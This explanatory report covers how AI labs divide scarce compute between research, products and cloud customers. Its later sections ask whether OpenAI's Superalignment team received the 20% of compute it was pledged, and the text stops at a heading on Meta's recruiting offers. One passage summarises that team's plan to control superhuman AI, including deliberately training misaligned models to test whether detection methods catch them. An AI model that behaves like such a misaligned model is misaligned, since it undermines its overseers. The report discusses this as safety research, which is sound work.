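Google told Bloomberg that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for allocating compute, which balances the needs of current customers and users with long-term investment in research. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, said in April 2026 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison of the payments company Stripe, that he spends a dedicated hour every week on compute allocation. He reviews in some detail how much compute each project and team is using, and looks forward to having AI help him with the task. Google has always had a compute budget, he said, but now it is "acutely constrained". Even Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, needs TPUs.

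An hour a week is a lot of a chief executive's time, but it isn't enough for Pichai to judge individual experiments at DeepMind, where Yates puts the staff at about 6,000. He can move large blocks of chips between DeepMind, Search, Cloud and Waymo. Koray Kavukcuoglu presumably now makes the decisions within the lab. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that Google put him in charge of AI research and operations in 2026, while Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, gave up day-to-day management to become its chairman. Goldie, who worked under the earlier management, described having to ask "like 10 layers above me" for permission.

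Pichai set out his priorities for the chips when he presented the results for the second quarter of 2026, as quoted in CRN's *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise* (2026). The first is whatever Google needs to compete at the frontier of developing artificial general intelligence, AI that performs on a par with people. The second is running Google's own models for consumers and businesses. For customers who want only the chips, Google increasingly tries to put TPUs in the customers' data centres or those of partners such as the investment firm Blackstone, which relieves some of the demand on Google's own data centres.

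He has also said on a podcast that the cloud business is "foregoing short-term revenues" to support frontier AI, according to Mint's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says company is giving up short-term cloud revenue*. He didn't say how much, as Outlook India's *Google Cloud Is "Forgoing" Revenue For AI Research, Says Sundar Pichai* points out, but cloud revenue grew by 82% in the second quarter, to $24.8 billion, so the company can at least bear the loss. His claim fits what he told staff at a company meeting the previous November. He said then that a lack of compute was limiting access to Veo, Google's video generator, and holding back cloud sales, according to a CNBC report relayed by Huy Đức (2025) in *Google đặt mục tiêu 'nhân đôi năng lực phục vụ của AI'*.

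Pichai also said on Cheeky Pint that anything Google has promised a cloud customer is "sacrosanct", because it is in a contract. His priorities therefore apply when Google plans its capacity, but Google can't take back capacity it has already sold, even for Gemini. This may explain why researchers say that customers are taking their chips despite those priorities. Google plans its capacity early. According to Mint, Pichai said that today's compute is the result of decisions he made in 2024, and that finding room for a new customer in 2027 would be "incredibly difficult".

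Google's spending suggests that frontier work can come first and still leave a large amount of computing power for customers. Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment* reports that Pichai said half of Google's capital investment was going to Cloud. He had put the total for 2026 at $175 billion to $185 billion, so Cloud's half would be about $90 billion. That money covers buildings and equipment, so it doesn't show exactly how Google divides its chips.

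Pichai's priority protects only the development of frontier models. Dai's visual reasoning project would have been inside DeepMind, but the priority didn't cover it. Pichai can therefore be right that DeepMind gets what it needs, even though Dai couldn't get what he needed. A start-up that rents TPUs from Google Cloud has a contract, which gives it a firmer claim to them than a Google researcher has, because managers can pause the researcher's project for a quarter. Dai gave this as one of the attractions of leaving. If you pay for a year of compute, he said, "No one's going to take it away from you."

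### A market or a central plan?

A price gives a lab information that a request form can't, because anybody can write that a project is urgent. Under the credit system, a researcher who wanted twice as many chips in a given week had to give up something else, and when the price rose, people whose work could wait had a reason to delay it. Nobody had to read a proposal or attend a meeting. Dai could have spent his credits on a first small test with pictures of board games without explaining himself to anyone.

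But a price in credits measures only what researchers want relative to their budgets. If everyone gets the same budget, a researcher with a dull project and credits to spare will outbid one who has a brilliant project but has run out. The price at Brain also couldn't show what a chip would have earned elsewhere in the company. This mattered less when models were small. Today, a trade-off between Gemini, Waymo and a bank's cloud contract needs somebody who can see all three, so Pichai's weekly hour is a better way to decide it than a market among researchers.

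The market worked worst for very large runs. One reason is that buying in bulk drives up the buyer's own price, as in the example above. The other is that a large run needs everybody to agree, because half of one is close to worthless. Suppose a run depends on 19 colleagues, each 90% likely to say yes. If they decide independently, the chance that all 19 agree is about 14%. Even 90% is generous, because each of them would be giving up months of their own work for a model that would mainly build somebody else's reputation, and that they could probably use afterwards whether or not they had contributed.

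Luan thinks Google lost the lead in language models because of this. Researchers at Google had invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and Shazeer was already talking about trillion-parameter models in 2017. While Luan was helping scale up GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, he woke up every day worried that Shazeer would build such a model first. In his view, Google should have given Shazeer half of its TPUs, and "then I think they would have destroyed us".

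He is one of the few people who have seen both companies from the inside, but he learned how the credit market worked only after he moved to Google. In his account, his old team at OpenAI also wins through focus and courage. The market didn't prevent Google from training PaLM, a very large model, before the merger, though the chips may have been obtained outside the market. The market probably delayed such runs, and a delay of a year or two can be decisive in a race.

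A market could deal with this problem if researchers could borrow against future credits or if the leadership kept a large reserve of credits for big bids, though such a reserve is already a form of central planning. In practice, labs mix markets and central planning, and the debate is over how much of each to use. Google has one big block and a pool for individuals. OpenAI has something similar, with ranked projects and flexible pools for managers.

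Central priority also has a poor record. Modern Descartes credits Brain's freewheeling, bottom-up culture with TPUs, the transformer and TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning toolkit. Nobody has said when the credit market started, so it may have played no part in these inventions, but none of them came from an instruction to improve the current flagship. Concentrating the chips hasn't made Google the leader either. When The Straits Times reported on the change of leadership, the company was months behind schedule with its most powerful model and was losing researchers, including Dean, to start-ups and rivals. The newspaper's sources blamed decision-making split between two continents more than the allocation of compute, and Google might have done even worse with its chips scattered.

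If large runs need central control and odd ideas need a budget that no one else controls, it matters a lot whether individuals keep their pool when a big run needs those chips. In 2024, if Dai is right, they did not. A guaranteed minimum would fix that, but it could make the main run slightly smaller or later. In the example with 100,000 chips, protecting half of the individuals' pool would leave 90,000 for the main run, so a run that needed 95,000 would be 5,000 short. Google hasn't said whether it guarantees such a minimum.

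## What do people at Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Chinese labs say about rationing?

### Nvidia

Nvidia's own researchers are short of GPUs. Bryan Catanzaro leads the company's applied deep learning research, with teams working on graphics, speech recognition and simulation. In April 2026 he said that securing compute for them had become one of his main jobs. He said chief executive Jensen Huang responds, "I'm sorry, Bryan, but those are sold" (Goldman, 2026, *Even Nvidia’s own research teams can’t get enough GPUs*).

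A GPU costs more than $30,000. If Huang gave Catanzaro another 1,000 of them, Nvidia would lose or postpone at least $30 million in sales to customers who are already waiting. By comparison, a lab that rents 1,000 GPUs for a week at $2 an hour each pays about $336,000. It's easy to understand why Huang says no, since he can calculate the lost sales but can only guess at the value of the research.

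Amazon also sells the kind of chips its researchers need. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, wrote in a letter to shareholders that customers had largely bought up some of the company's AI chips years in advance, according to a GeekWire report that Goldman cites in the same newsletter. This is at most a hint about how much computing power Amazon's own researchers can get.

Catanzaro's account is useful because he asks for chips himself and spoke on the record while still in the job. But he gave no numbers, and it's good advertising for Nvidia if people hear that its GPUs are so popular that even Nvidia can't spare any. It's also unclear what his teams are short of. He said that they use AI heavily in their work and that their main complaint is that they want "higher limits", which could apply to their use of AI tools, the GPUs for their experiments, or both.

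Catanzaro thinks the shortage has had one good effect, which is that it pushed his team to make Nemotron, its family of models that anyone can download, use GPUs efficiently. Nvidia has another reason to want efficient models. When AI gets cheaper to run, people find more uses for it and buy more chips, an effect Catanzaro called Jevons paradox. If he's right, his team's efficient models also increase demand from the customers who get chips before his team does.

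Getting resources for Nemotron has recently become easier. Catanzaro said that colleagues had come to understand its importance over the previous six months, which he credited partly to "better storytelling". He now presents the project as important to Nvidia's future, because the company wants outside developers to keep building on its hardware. A speech recognition team would probably have more trouble making that case.

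### Meta

There is much more testimony about Meta, partly because so many of the people involved have left. The first big dispute was inside FAIR, the Fundamental AI Research lab that Mark Zuckerberg and the computer scientist Yann LeCun founded in 2013. In 2022 a mostly American team there released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A team in Paris was working on Llama, a smaller model that it thought could compete with larger ones. According to *Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention*, McKay's summary of a 2023 report by The Information, the Paris team felt it was getting too little compute compared with the OPT team, and the argument went up the chain of command.

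The team with the smaller model could plausibly need more chips, as it said it wanted, because training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the model's size. A small model trained on a great deal of text can take as much compute to train as a large one. It saves compute later, when people use it.

Joelle Pineau, then the head of FAIR, told The Information that a group of leaders from different parts of the business met roughly once a month to decide how to allocate compute. She admitted to "some tension" between the Llama team and others. Her account is the best evidence on how Meta made these decisions, because she ran the lab and had no obvious reason to invent tension there. But it is three years old, and Meta has reorganised its AI work several times since.

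Monthly decisions let a company take chips away from a failing project quickly, but they can also disrupt a team in the middle of a long run. For example, if a run lasts three months and the team has a 90% chance of keeping its chips at each monthly meeting, it has about a 73% chance of finishing without an interruption. Leaders can avoid this by promising chips for the whole run, but then they will be committed to some bad runs.

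Meta released Llama in February 2023, then dropped OPT and moved people from both teams to Llama 2. By September, more than half of the Llama paper's 14 authors had left the company. Many quit "embittered" by the fight over compute, according to the opening of The Information's report, which Slashdot reproduced. The report cites people with direct knowledge of the matter.

The team that felt short of chips built the model that Meta kept. In 2022 the OPT team had a finished model to show and the Paris team had mainly a theory about efficiency, though in hindsight the original division looks like a mistake. People also had reasons other than compute to leave. Antoine Bordes, who ran FAIR in Paris, resigned a week before Llama came out, exhausted from working Californian hours. Meta had started company-wide layoffs a few months earlier. Two of the Llama researchers later founded Mistral, a French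 start-up worth $6 billion by 2025, and might well have done so even with all the chips they wanted.

After Llama 2, a product group called GenAI took over the model, and in January 2024 Meta combined this group with FAIR. For *Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say*, Goldman (2025) spoke in April 2025 to seven former employees, who said FAIR got less compute for its projects than the generative AI teams. Meta replied that it doesn't comment on compute allocation.

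The claim is plausible, since GenAI was training Meta's large models, but it doesn't establish that FAIR had too little compute. Training a large language model takes far more chips than most research on robotics or speech. The article gives no figures, and every former employee whose departure date it gives had left by the end of 2023. One researcher remembered that "you could pitch a project to your manager and just do it", but he left in 2021, so anything he knows about FAIR's compute in 2025 must be secondhand. He also said that Microsoft's research lab had become less supportive of academic work too. This is weak evidence about Microsoft because he was an outsider there, and he didn't mention its chips.

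LeCun, who was running FAIR temporarily, denied that the lab was dying. He argued that because GenAI handled products, FAIR could return to long-term research. That arrangement may have freed his researchers' time, but it wouldn't have given them more chips if GenAI's work came first.

Some former employees thought Meta was right to favour products. Erik Meijer, whose team Meta laid off in 2022, said that it would be great if FAIR disappeared, and that companies interested in fundamental research should give universities money without conditions. But William Falcon, who did part of his PhD research at FAIR, remembered it as a professor's work "with a lot more compute", and few universities could provide that much. FAIR also produced Llama, which brought Meta back into contention a few months after ChatGPT caught the company unprepared in late 2022. If Meta had closed the lab in 2021, it would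 have had to start from much further behind.

FAIR and GenAI both competed for computing power with Meta's larger social network business, which uses AI to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Meta said on its earnings call for the first quarter of 2025 that most of its capital spending supported this core business (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025, *Meta Superintelligence*). Like Anthropic's prospectus, this statement is more trustworthy than a remark in an interview. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI infrastructure that year, so its language models may have had plenty of chips even with a minority share.

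More chips might not have prevented the problems with Llama 4, the model series Meta released to heavy criticism in April 2025. Patel and colleagues, writing for the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, blame those problems on competing research directions and a lack of leaders willing to choose between them. They say the team put some design choices into Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, without proper ablations (experiments that remove or change one feature to measure its effect).

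One such choice was to have the model process text in fixed-size blocks. In most of its layers, the first word of a block had no access to the words before it. A model that reasons at length fills more than one block, so it can lose track of its argument at the boundary. Patel and colleagues believe Meta lacked the tests to discover this beforehand. If so, the company saved a little compute on experiments and wasted far more on the final run. They name no sources for this view, so it's weaker evidence than Pineau's account.

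In 2025 Zuckerberg set up Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI. Wang announced in a memo that a small team called TBD Lab would train and scale the large models. FAIR would become "an innovation engine", and the new organisation would try to integrate and scale many of its ideas, according to The Verge's *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*. Wang was assigning tasks here rather than computing power, but TBD Lab's task needs the most chips.

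Even some of Zuckerberg's new recruits resented competing internally for things Meta had promised them, such as computing power, according to a single unnamed former insider cited in the Financial Times' *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*. Meta responded that it believed TBD Lab had the most compute per researcher in the industry. Both statements can be true, since Meta was talking about an average.

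By December 2025 the dispute was over what Wang's team should work on. According to a New York Times report that Sherwood News summarised, product chief Chris Cox and technology chief Andrew Bosworth wanted the team to focus on training a model on Instagram and Facebook data to improve feeds and advertising. Wang resisted. Meta was also planning to move money to Wang's team from Bosworth's division, which makes smart glasses and virtual worlds. These arguments over goals and budgets also affect how chips are used, since a team that has to improve advertising has less compute left for other work.

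Zuckerberg has said more about how Meta will obtain compute than about how it divides what it has. In January 2026 he announced an organisation called Meta Compute (Goldman, 2026, *Why Meta is positioning itself as an AI infrastructure giant*). Santosh Janardhan runs the data centres, and Daniel Gross plans how much computing power Meta will need years from now. As Zuckerberg described them, neither job includes settling disputes between research teams. It's unclear whether a group like Pineau's still meets every month.

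In June 2026 Meta also told employees that it would limit their use of AI tools by rationing tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, The Information (2026) reported. Only weeks earlier, it had been pushing them to use AI more. The limits apply to finished models, not to chips for experiments, but a researcher who relies on AI to write code could run short of both tokens and chips.

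### Anthropic

Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling up reinforcement learning at Anthropic, has explained why a lab might deliberately give a promising method very little compute. In *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why a lab would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a base model (the product of pre-training) and only about a million on reinforcement learning. The smaller figure is approximate because Patel was recalling it from a blog post by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

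Douglas compared the decision to launching a space mission. A ship that leaves later with better technology can overtake one that left earlier, so it may be better to improve the technology first. Similarly, he said, a lab wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits a large amount of compute.

For example, suppose a lab has 10 million chip-hours for reinforcement learning, and each million produces one unit of improvement with the current method. If the lab uses them all now, it gets 10 units. If it uses 1 million on experiments and finds a method that works twice as well, the remaining 9 million produce 18 units.

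Chip-hours can't be stored, so a chip reserved for a future method is wasted unless somebody else uses it in the meantime. Waiting therefore suits a lab that can use its chips for pre-training or serving customers until the method is ready, but the reinforcement learning team then has to get those chips back. A lab also loses more by waiting if a competitor already has the better method.

Douglas also pointed out that reinforcement learning adds skills to a base model gradually, so a lab can start small, look at the results and then add compute. OpenAI used ten times as much compute for its reasoning model o3 as for its predecessor, o1. But in pre-training, a mistake discovered halfway through can ruin the whole run. A reinforcement learning team can therefore ask for chips in instalments and bring new evidence each time, whereas a pre-training team needs a large commitment before it has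 much to show.

His colleague Trenton Bricken, who studies the inner workings of models, explained why pre-training may also teach a model more per chip-hour. The model gets feedback on every token it predicts during pre-training, but in reinforcement learning it may get a single signal at the end of a long task, such as whether it won a game of chess. Bricken saw no reason the model couldn't learn new abilities from such signals, but the lab has to spend computing power on many more attempts.

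A lab can reduce that number by spending money on people instead. Staff can break a hard task into steps and reward the model for each one, or the lab can skip this work and let the model keep trying until it succeeds. Douglas said labs have to weigh the compute they are willing to use against the cost of people's time, and that the right balance depends on the task. He wouldn't say where labs set it.

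These remarks are good evidence of how a researcher at Anthropic thinks about the problem, but they show little about how the company allocates computing power. Douglas was mostly talking about labs in general and didn't name anyone who makes the decision. He also expected the low spending on reinforcement learning to end soon, because everyone was scaling it up. Anthropic's prospectus and Krishna Rao's reported minimum for model development are better evidence of how researchers and customers compete for computing power.

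### Chinese labs

Chinese labs are short of chips mainly because they can't buy enough of Nvidia's. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the American research institute Ai2, visited many of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026 and spoke to people at Moonshot, Z.ai, Xiaomi and Alibaba's Qwen team, among others. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he wrote that Nvidia's chips are the standard for training and that a lack of them limits everyone's progress. He thought the labs would obviously buy more if they could.

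Many of these labs also have Huawei chips, and the people Lambert met spoke well of them for serving models to users. If a lab can serve its users on Huawei chips and save its Nvidia chips for training, a new customer could take less computing power away from research than at a lab that uses the same chips for both. This only works if the lab has enough Huawei chips, and Lambert doesn't say how many the labs have.

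Customer demand could grow a lot. The labs disagree about whether Chinese companies will treat AI like software, on which they spend little, or like cloud computing, on which they spend heavily. Lambert leaned towards the second view, partly because nearly all the developers he met were devoted to Claude, even though it is nominally banned in China.

He also found that Chinese researchers spend a meaningful part of their time building the tasks and scoring systems for reinforcement learning. American labs often buy these, and Lambert had heard of single ones costing more than $10 million. The Chinese researchers said that their country's data companies made poor products and that it was often better to do the work themselves. This also looks like Douglas's trade between compute and people's time, with Chinese labs using more of the time they have in abundance, but the researchers didn't give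 that as their reason.

Students do much of the work at these labs. Interconnected (2026), a newsletter by another member of the group, reports that PhD students intern for one or two years, with full access to data and compute so that they can come up with ideas and run experiments. Full access presumably means that they can use the cluster as other employees do, so they would still have to share too few chips with everyone else.

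Lambert thinks researchers at Chinese labs are more willing than Americans to see their ideas dropped for the good of the final model. He mentioned heavy rumours that Meta's Llama organisation had collapsed under competing personal interests. He had also heard that labs sometimes need to pay top researchers to stop complaining that their ideas were left out of the final model, though he wasn't sure this was exactly true. If he's right about this cultural difference, refusing someone compute causes less trouble in a Chinese lab, though students there may also keep quiet because they have less power to object.

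Lambert was a guest, so his hosts had reason to make a good impression. A reader who claimed to work at one of the labs commented that the rivalry between them was real and that people had probably hidden it from him. They could also have hidden quarrels inside their own labs. Lambert's statement about the shortage is more reliable because he heard about it at many labs, but neither he nor Interconnected describes how any one lab decides whose experiment runs first.

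### What the shortages have in common

At these companies too, researchers seem more likely to get chips when they can connect their work to the company's top priority. Catanzaro says Nemotron is about Nvidia's future. FAIR's place in Wang's plan depends on producing ideas the rest of the organisation can use.

Catanzaro's claim that scarcity produces efficient methods has some support elsewhere. The Paris team built an efficient model while it felt short of chips. Chinese labs have stayed within three to nine months of the American frontier, by the estimate Lambert cites, despite lacking the hardware they want. But nobody knows what these teams would have built with more compute, and there are no interviews about ideas that researchers dropped untested because they lacked compute. The Paris team also chose a small model because it believed in the approach, so its lack of chips may have had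 little to do with the design.

The shortages differ in how easily a company could end them. Huang could give his researchers more GPUs if he were willing to disappoint some customers. Zuckerberg could move chips from advertising to research, or from one lab to another, but he would lose revenue or anger the lab that lost them. The head of a Chinese lab can also move chips between teams, but can't get more of the best ones by making research a higher priority. A refusal at Nvidia or Meta therefore reflects the company's priorities, but a Chinese lab may refuse only because it can't get the chips.

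| Company | Who decides | What research competes with | Main witnesses | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki, within research | Products such as ChatGPT | Chen, Pachocki and Greg Brockman, who grant chips | 2025–2026 |
| Google | Sundar Pichai for large blocks, managers within DeepMind | Google's products and cloud customers | Pichai and four former researchers | April–July 2026 |
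| Nvidia | Jensen Huang, at least for large requests | Sales of GPUs | Bryan Catanzaro, who asks for chips | April 2026 |
| Meta | In 2023, a group of business leaders about once a month; unclear since | Feeds, advertising and rival model teams | Joelle Pineau and former employees | 2023 and 2025 |
| Anthropic | Unclear | Customers and other kinds of training | Sholto Douglas and the company's prospectus | 2025 and October 2026 |
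| Chinese labs | Unclear | Other experiments, for too few Nvidia chips | Nathan Lambert, a visitor | May 2026 |

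## Did OpenAI's safety team get the computing power it was promised?

OpenAI's safety team almost certainly did not get the computing power it was promised, at least as the team understood the promise. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, which a new Superalignment team would lead. According to people who knew that work, executives repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months. It is harder to say whether the company also broke the promise as written, because it never explained how to count the 20%.

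### The pledge and the refusals

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, gave themselves four years to solve the problem of aligning superintelligent AI. They wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it at scale on vast amounts of compute. They also planned to have AI systems help check work that people can't judge themselves, and to deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their tests would catch them. This work takes a lot of chips when the models are large. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as writing at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount". The announcement was also a job advertisement, so some researchers may have joined because of the promise.

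Most of what outsiders know about the next ten months comes from a Fortune investigation. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said its quarterly budget never came close to 20%. When the team asked for flex compute between budget rounds, senior executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute kept it from pursuing more ambitious ideas.

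In November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, had voted for the firing and told Altman about it. The staff rebelled and Altman returned. Sutskever lost his board seat and never came back to work, although he didn't formally leave until May 2024. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems with compute got worse after Altman's firing and return. One disagreed and said the team had been short of compute from the start.

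On 17 May 2024, Leike announced his resignation. He wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had quit because he distrusted its leaders, said that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI had left by August (Goldman, *Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024).

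Leike's statement is strong evidence because he led the team, used his own name and took a risk by speaking. Under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, former staff could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that he hadn't known about this clause and that OpenAI had never enforced it. But Leike's claim is milder than Kahn's, since he wrote "sometimes" and was talking about the past few months. Kahn's sources agree on the main point, but they were close to one small team and may have formed their view together. The article doesn't give the size of any request or the share of compute the team received.

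OpenAI, McGrew and Murati didn't respond to Kahn. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike on X and wrote that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". Kahn quotes nothing from them about compute. That counts slightly against the company, because they could easily have said so if the team had received its 20%.

### How much was 20%?

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it would get 20% each year for four years, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. The choice matters a great deal when a company grows quickly. Suppose OpenAI's capacity was 100 units of compute a year in July 2023 and triples every year.

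| Meaning of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenAI's whole capacity* | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| A fifth of all compute each year | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 |
| A fifth of the July 2023 capacity each year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 |
| 20 units in all, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 |
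| 20 units in all, mostly at the end | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 |

Tripling is a fairly cautious assumption. Epoch AI estimates that the electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, and its computing power grew faster than that.

If OpenAI had given safety 20 units every year, the share would have dropped below 1% by the fourth year, even without any cuts. An employee who took "20%" to mean a fifth of the company's compute would have expected 800 units over the four years, forty times as many as the smallest version provides. News outlets also disagreed about the meaning. The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", and The Decoder as 20% of "today's" secured computing power.

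The most natural reading of the pledge is probably a fifth of the chips OpenAI had in July 2023, for four years. Chips can be reused, so setting aside 5% of them each year for four years doesn't add up to setting aside 20%. But OpenAI rents compute, and if it had secured a fixed amount of cloud time, it could have promised a fifth of that time, to be used at any point in the four years. "Secured" may also have included capacity that suppliers had promised but not yet delivered, which would make the pledge larger than the example suggests.

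If the pledge meant giving this team a fifth of OpenAI's July 2023 chips, OpenAI broke it in the first year, judging by Kahn's sources, who all said the team got nothing close to that. If it meant 5% a year, the sources' statement is too vague to settle the matter, since "nothing close to 20%" could be 2% or 6%. If OpenAI meant to provide most of the compute at the end, nobody can prove a breach before July 2027. That schedule could make sense, because the plan was to build an automated researcher first and run it at scale later, but OpenAI would have had good reason to tell the team about it.

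To make a promise like this credible, a lab has to state which total the share refers to and over what period, then publish the result. A fixed sum is easier to check. In February 2026 OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to a British government fund for outside alignment research, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and the fund's administrators will know whether the money arrives. But a fixed sum shrinks relative to a growing budget. Epoch AI reports Brockman's testimony that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. A share of each year's total would keep pace with that growth, though only the lab can measure that share.

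### Did the team's projects deserve the chips?

Perhaps the executives simply compared the requests and found better uses for the chips. OpenAI has refused other teams too. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) draws on ten current and former employees. People close to the company said researchers outside language models often got no compute, or too little to find out whether their ideas worked. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, left in January 2026 after the company denied his repeated requests. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Senior Talent Exodus as Focus Shifts Sharply Toward ChatGPT*, Pachocki thought OpenAI's existing approach was more promising than Tworek's.

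Mark Chen rejected this picture in a statement to which The Irish Times refers, saying that long-term, foundational research still received most of OpenAI's compute and included hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. That may be true even if teams outside language models get very little. Refusing a team compute at OpenAI therefore needn't reflect hostility to safety work. But these cases date from 2025 and 2026, and the Superalignment team worked on language models, the field OpenAI favours.

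Altman and Brockman's reply to Leike is consistent with them doubting the team's approach. Kahn summarises their plan as much more testing of models under development and less theory about how to make future models safe. Executives who believed in this plan would naturally give the team's requests low priority, without any ill will.

The timing suggests that politics also played a part. The team's proposals presumably didn't get worse in November 2023, yet five sources said its access to compute did. They also said Sutskever was the only member with enough political capital to win arguments over compute. Even Leike, who ran alignment and co-led the team, couldn't replace him. If they are right, the team lost compute because of a fight over who should run the company. But if the sixth source is right, the team was already short of compute while Sutskever, a co-founder with a board seat, was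 arguing for it, so a senior advocate wasn't enough. Tworek's case also suggests that seniority doesn't guarantee compute.

How executives measure merit also matters. When an experiment improves a coding model, the benefit appears in the next release and customers pay for it. Research on supervising systems smarter than people is useful only if somebody builds such systems, and even then the benefit may be an accident that never happens. Postponing this research for three months does no visible harm, so executives can postpone it in all 16 quarterly rounds over four years without ever deciding to abandon it.

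A reserved share of compute should protect research from that kind of comparison. Pachocki now uses similar reasoning to set aside compute for the methods he considers most scalable. Even if every project chosen over the team's requests was better by OpenAI's usual standards, that wouldn't justify the refusals, because OpenAI had promised the compute before it compared the projects.

A team of about 25 people might have been too small to use 20% of OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI's growth figures imply that it had roughly 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023, so 20% would have been 800 per team member. This could explain why the team didn't get the full 20%, but not why executives rejected its requests when it was far below that level and had experiments it wanted to run.

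David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in October 2026, doubts that resources are the main obstacle to alignment. "It's not that we haven't got the resources", he said in an interview quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. He thinks nobody knows how to align AI. If he's right, the full 20% might have led to little progress. But he was speaking more than two years after the team ended, when OpenAI had far more compute. Experiments, which need compute, are also one of the main ways to find out how.

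OpenAI said it had folded the team into its wider research organisation. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes wrote that the change might help but that critics had good reason to be sceptical. A safety researcher in a favoured team can use that team's chips, which may be better than a separate budget that executives keep small. But the researcher then depends on a manager with other goals, and it is much harder to work out how much compute safety work gets in total.

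### What have the labs disclosed since?

In July 2024, five senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research (US Senate, 2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise to allocate 20% to safety-related research "over multiple years" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). He added that OpenAI had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company, not just one team. Altman restated the commitment the next day in a post that NDTV reproduced. Neither revealed how much compute safety research was getting.

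Kwon had a point, because the 2023 announcement did say that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But the pledge was for aligning superintelligence, and the announcement described the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. If OpenAI now counts that existing work towards the 20%, it can meet the target much more easily.

The trial of Musk v. OpenAI in 2026 doesn't seem to have produced any figure for the Superalignment team's compute. Elon Musk, another co-founder, claimed that OpenAI had violated its charitable mission. The judge told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher, testified that OpenAI had become "more like a product-focused organization", as NeuronFeed reported. Her testimony supports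 Leike's complaint that "shiny products" had come before safety, but it isn't evidence about the team's compute. The jury sided with Altman in May, and Musk plans to appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026).

Brockman told Stratechery in September 2026 that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment", but he was promoting the Astra model and gave no number. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg column published in Mint, cites an outside estimate of 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimate too low but wouldn't provide their own figures. Headcount is a poor guide to compute, since one safety researcher may use thousands of chips and another none.

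Anthropic has come closest to answering the senators' question. In its snapshot of one week in July 2026, safety work used 6% of its AI R&D compute. R&D accounted for about two thirds of the company's compute spending in the first half of the year, so safety's share of all compute was roughly 4%, if the definitions match. That is far below 20%, but more than the 2.2% that safety research would get in the third year of the example if OpenAI reserved a fifth of its July 2023 capacity and never added to it.

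## Do more GPUs per researcher attract and keep scientists?

A promise of plentiful compute helps a lab recruit researchers, but there is much less evidence that it keeps them. OpenAI's pledge of compute to its safety team was partly a job advertisement, and two years later Meta made chips a central part of its offer to researchers at rival labs. Some accepted, while others stayed where they were for much less money. One researcher left Google even though it had offered her more compute to stay.

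### What Meta offered

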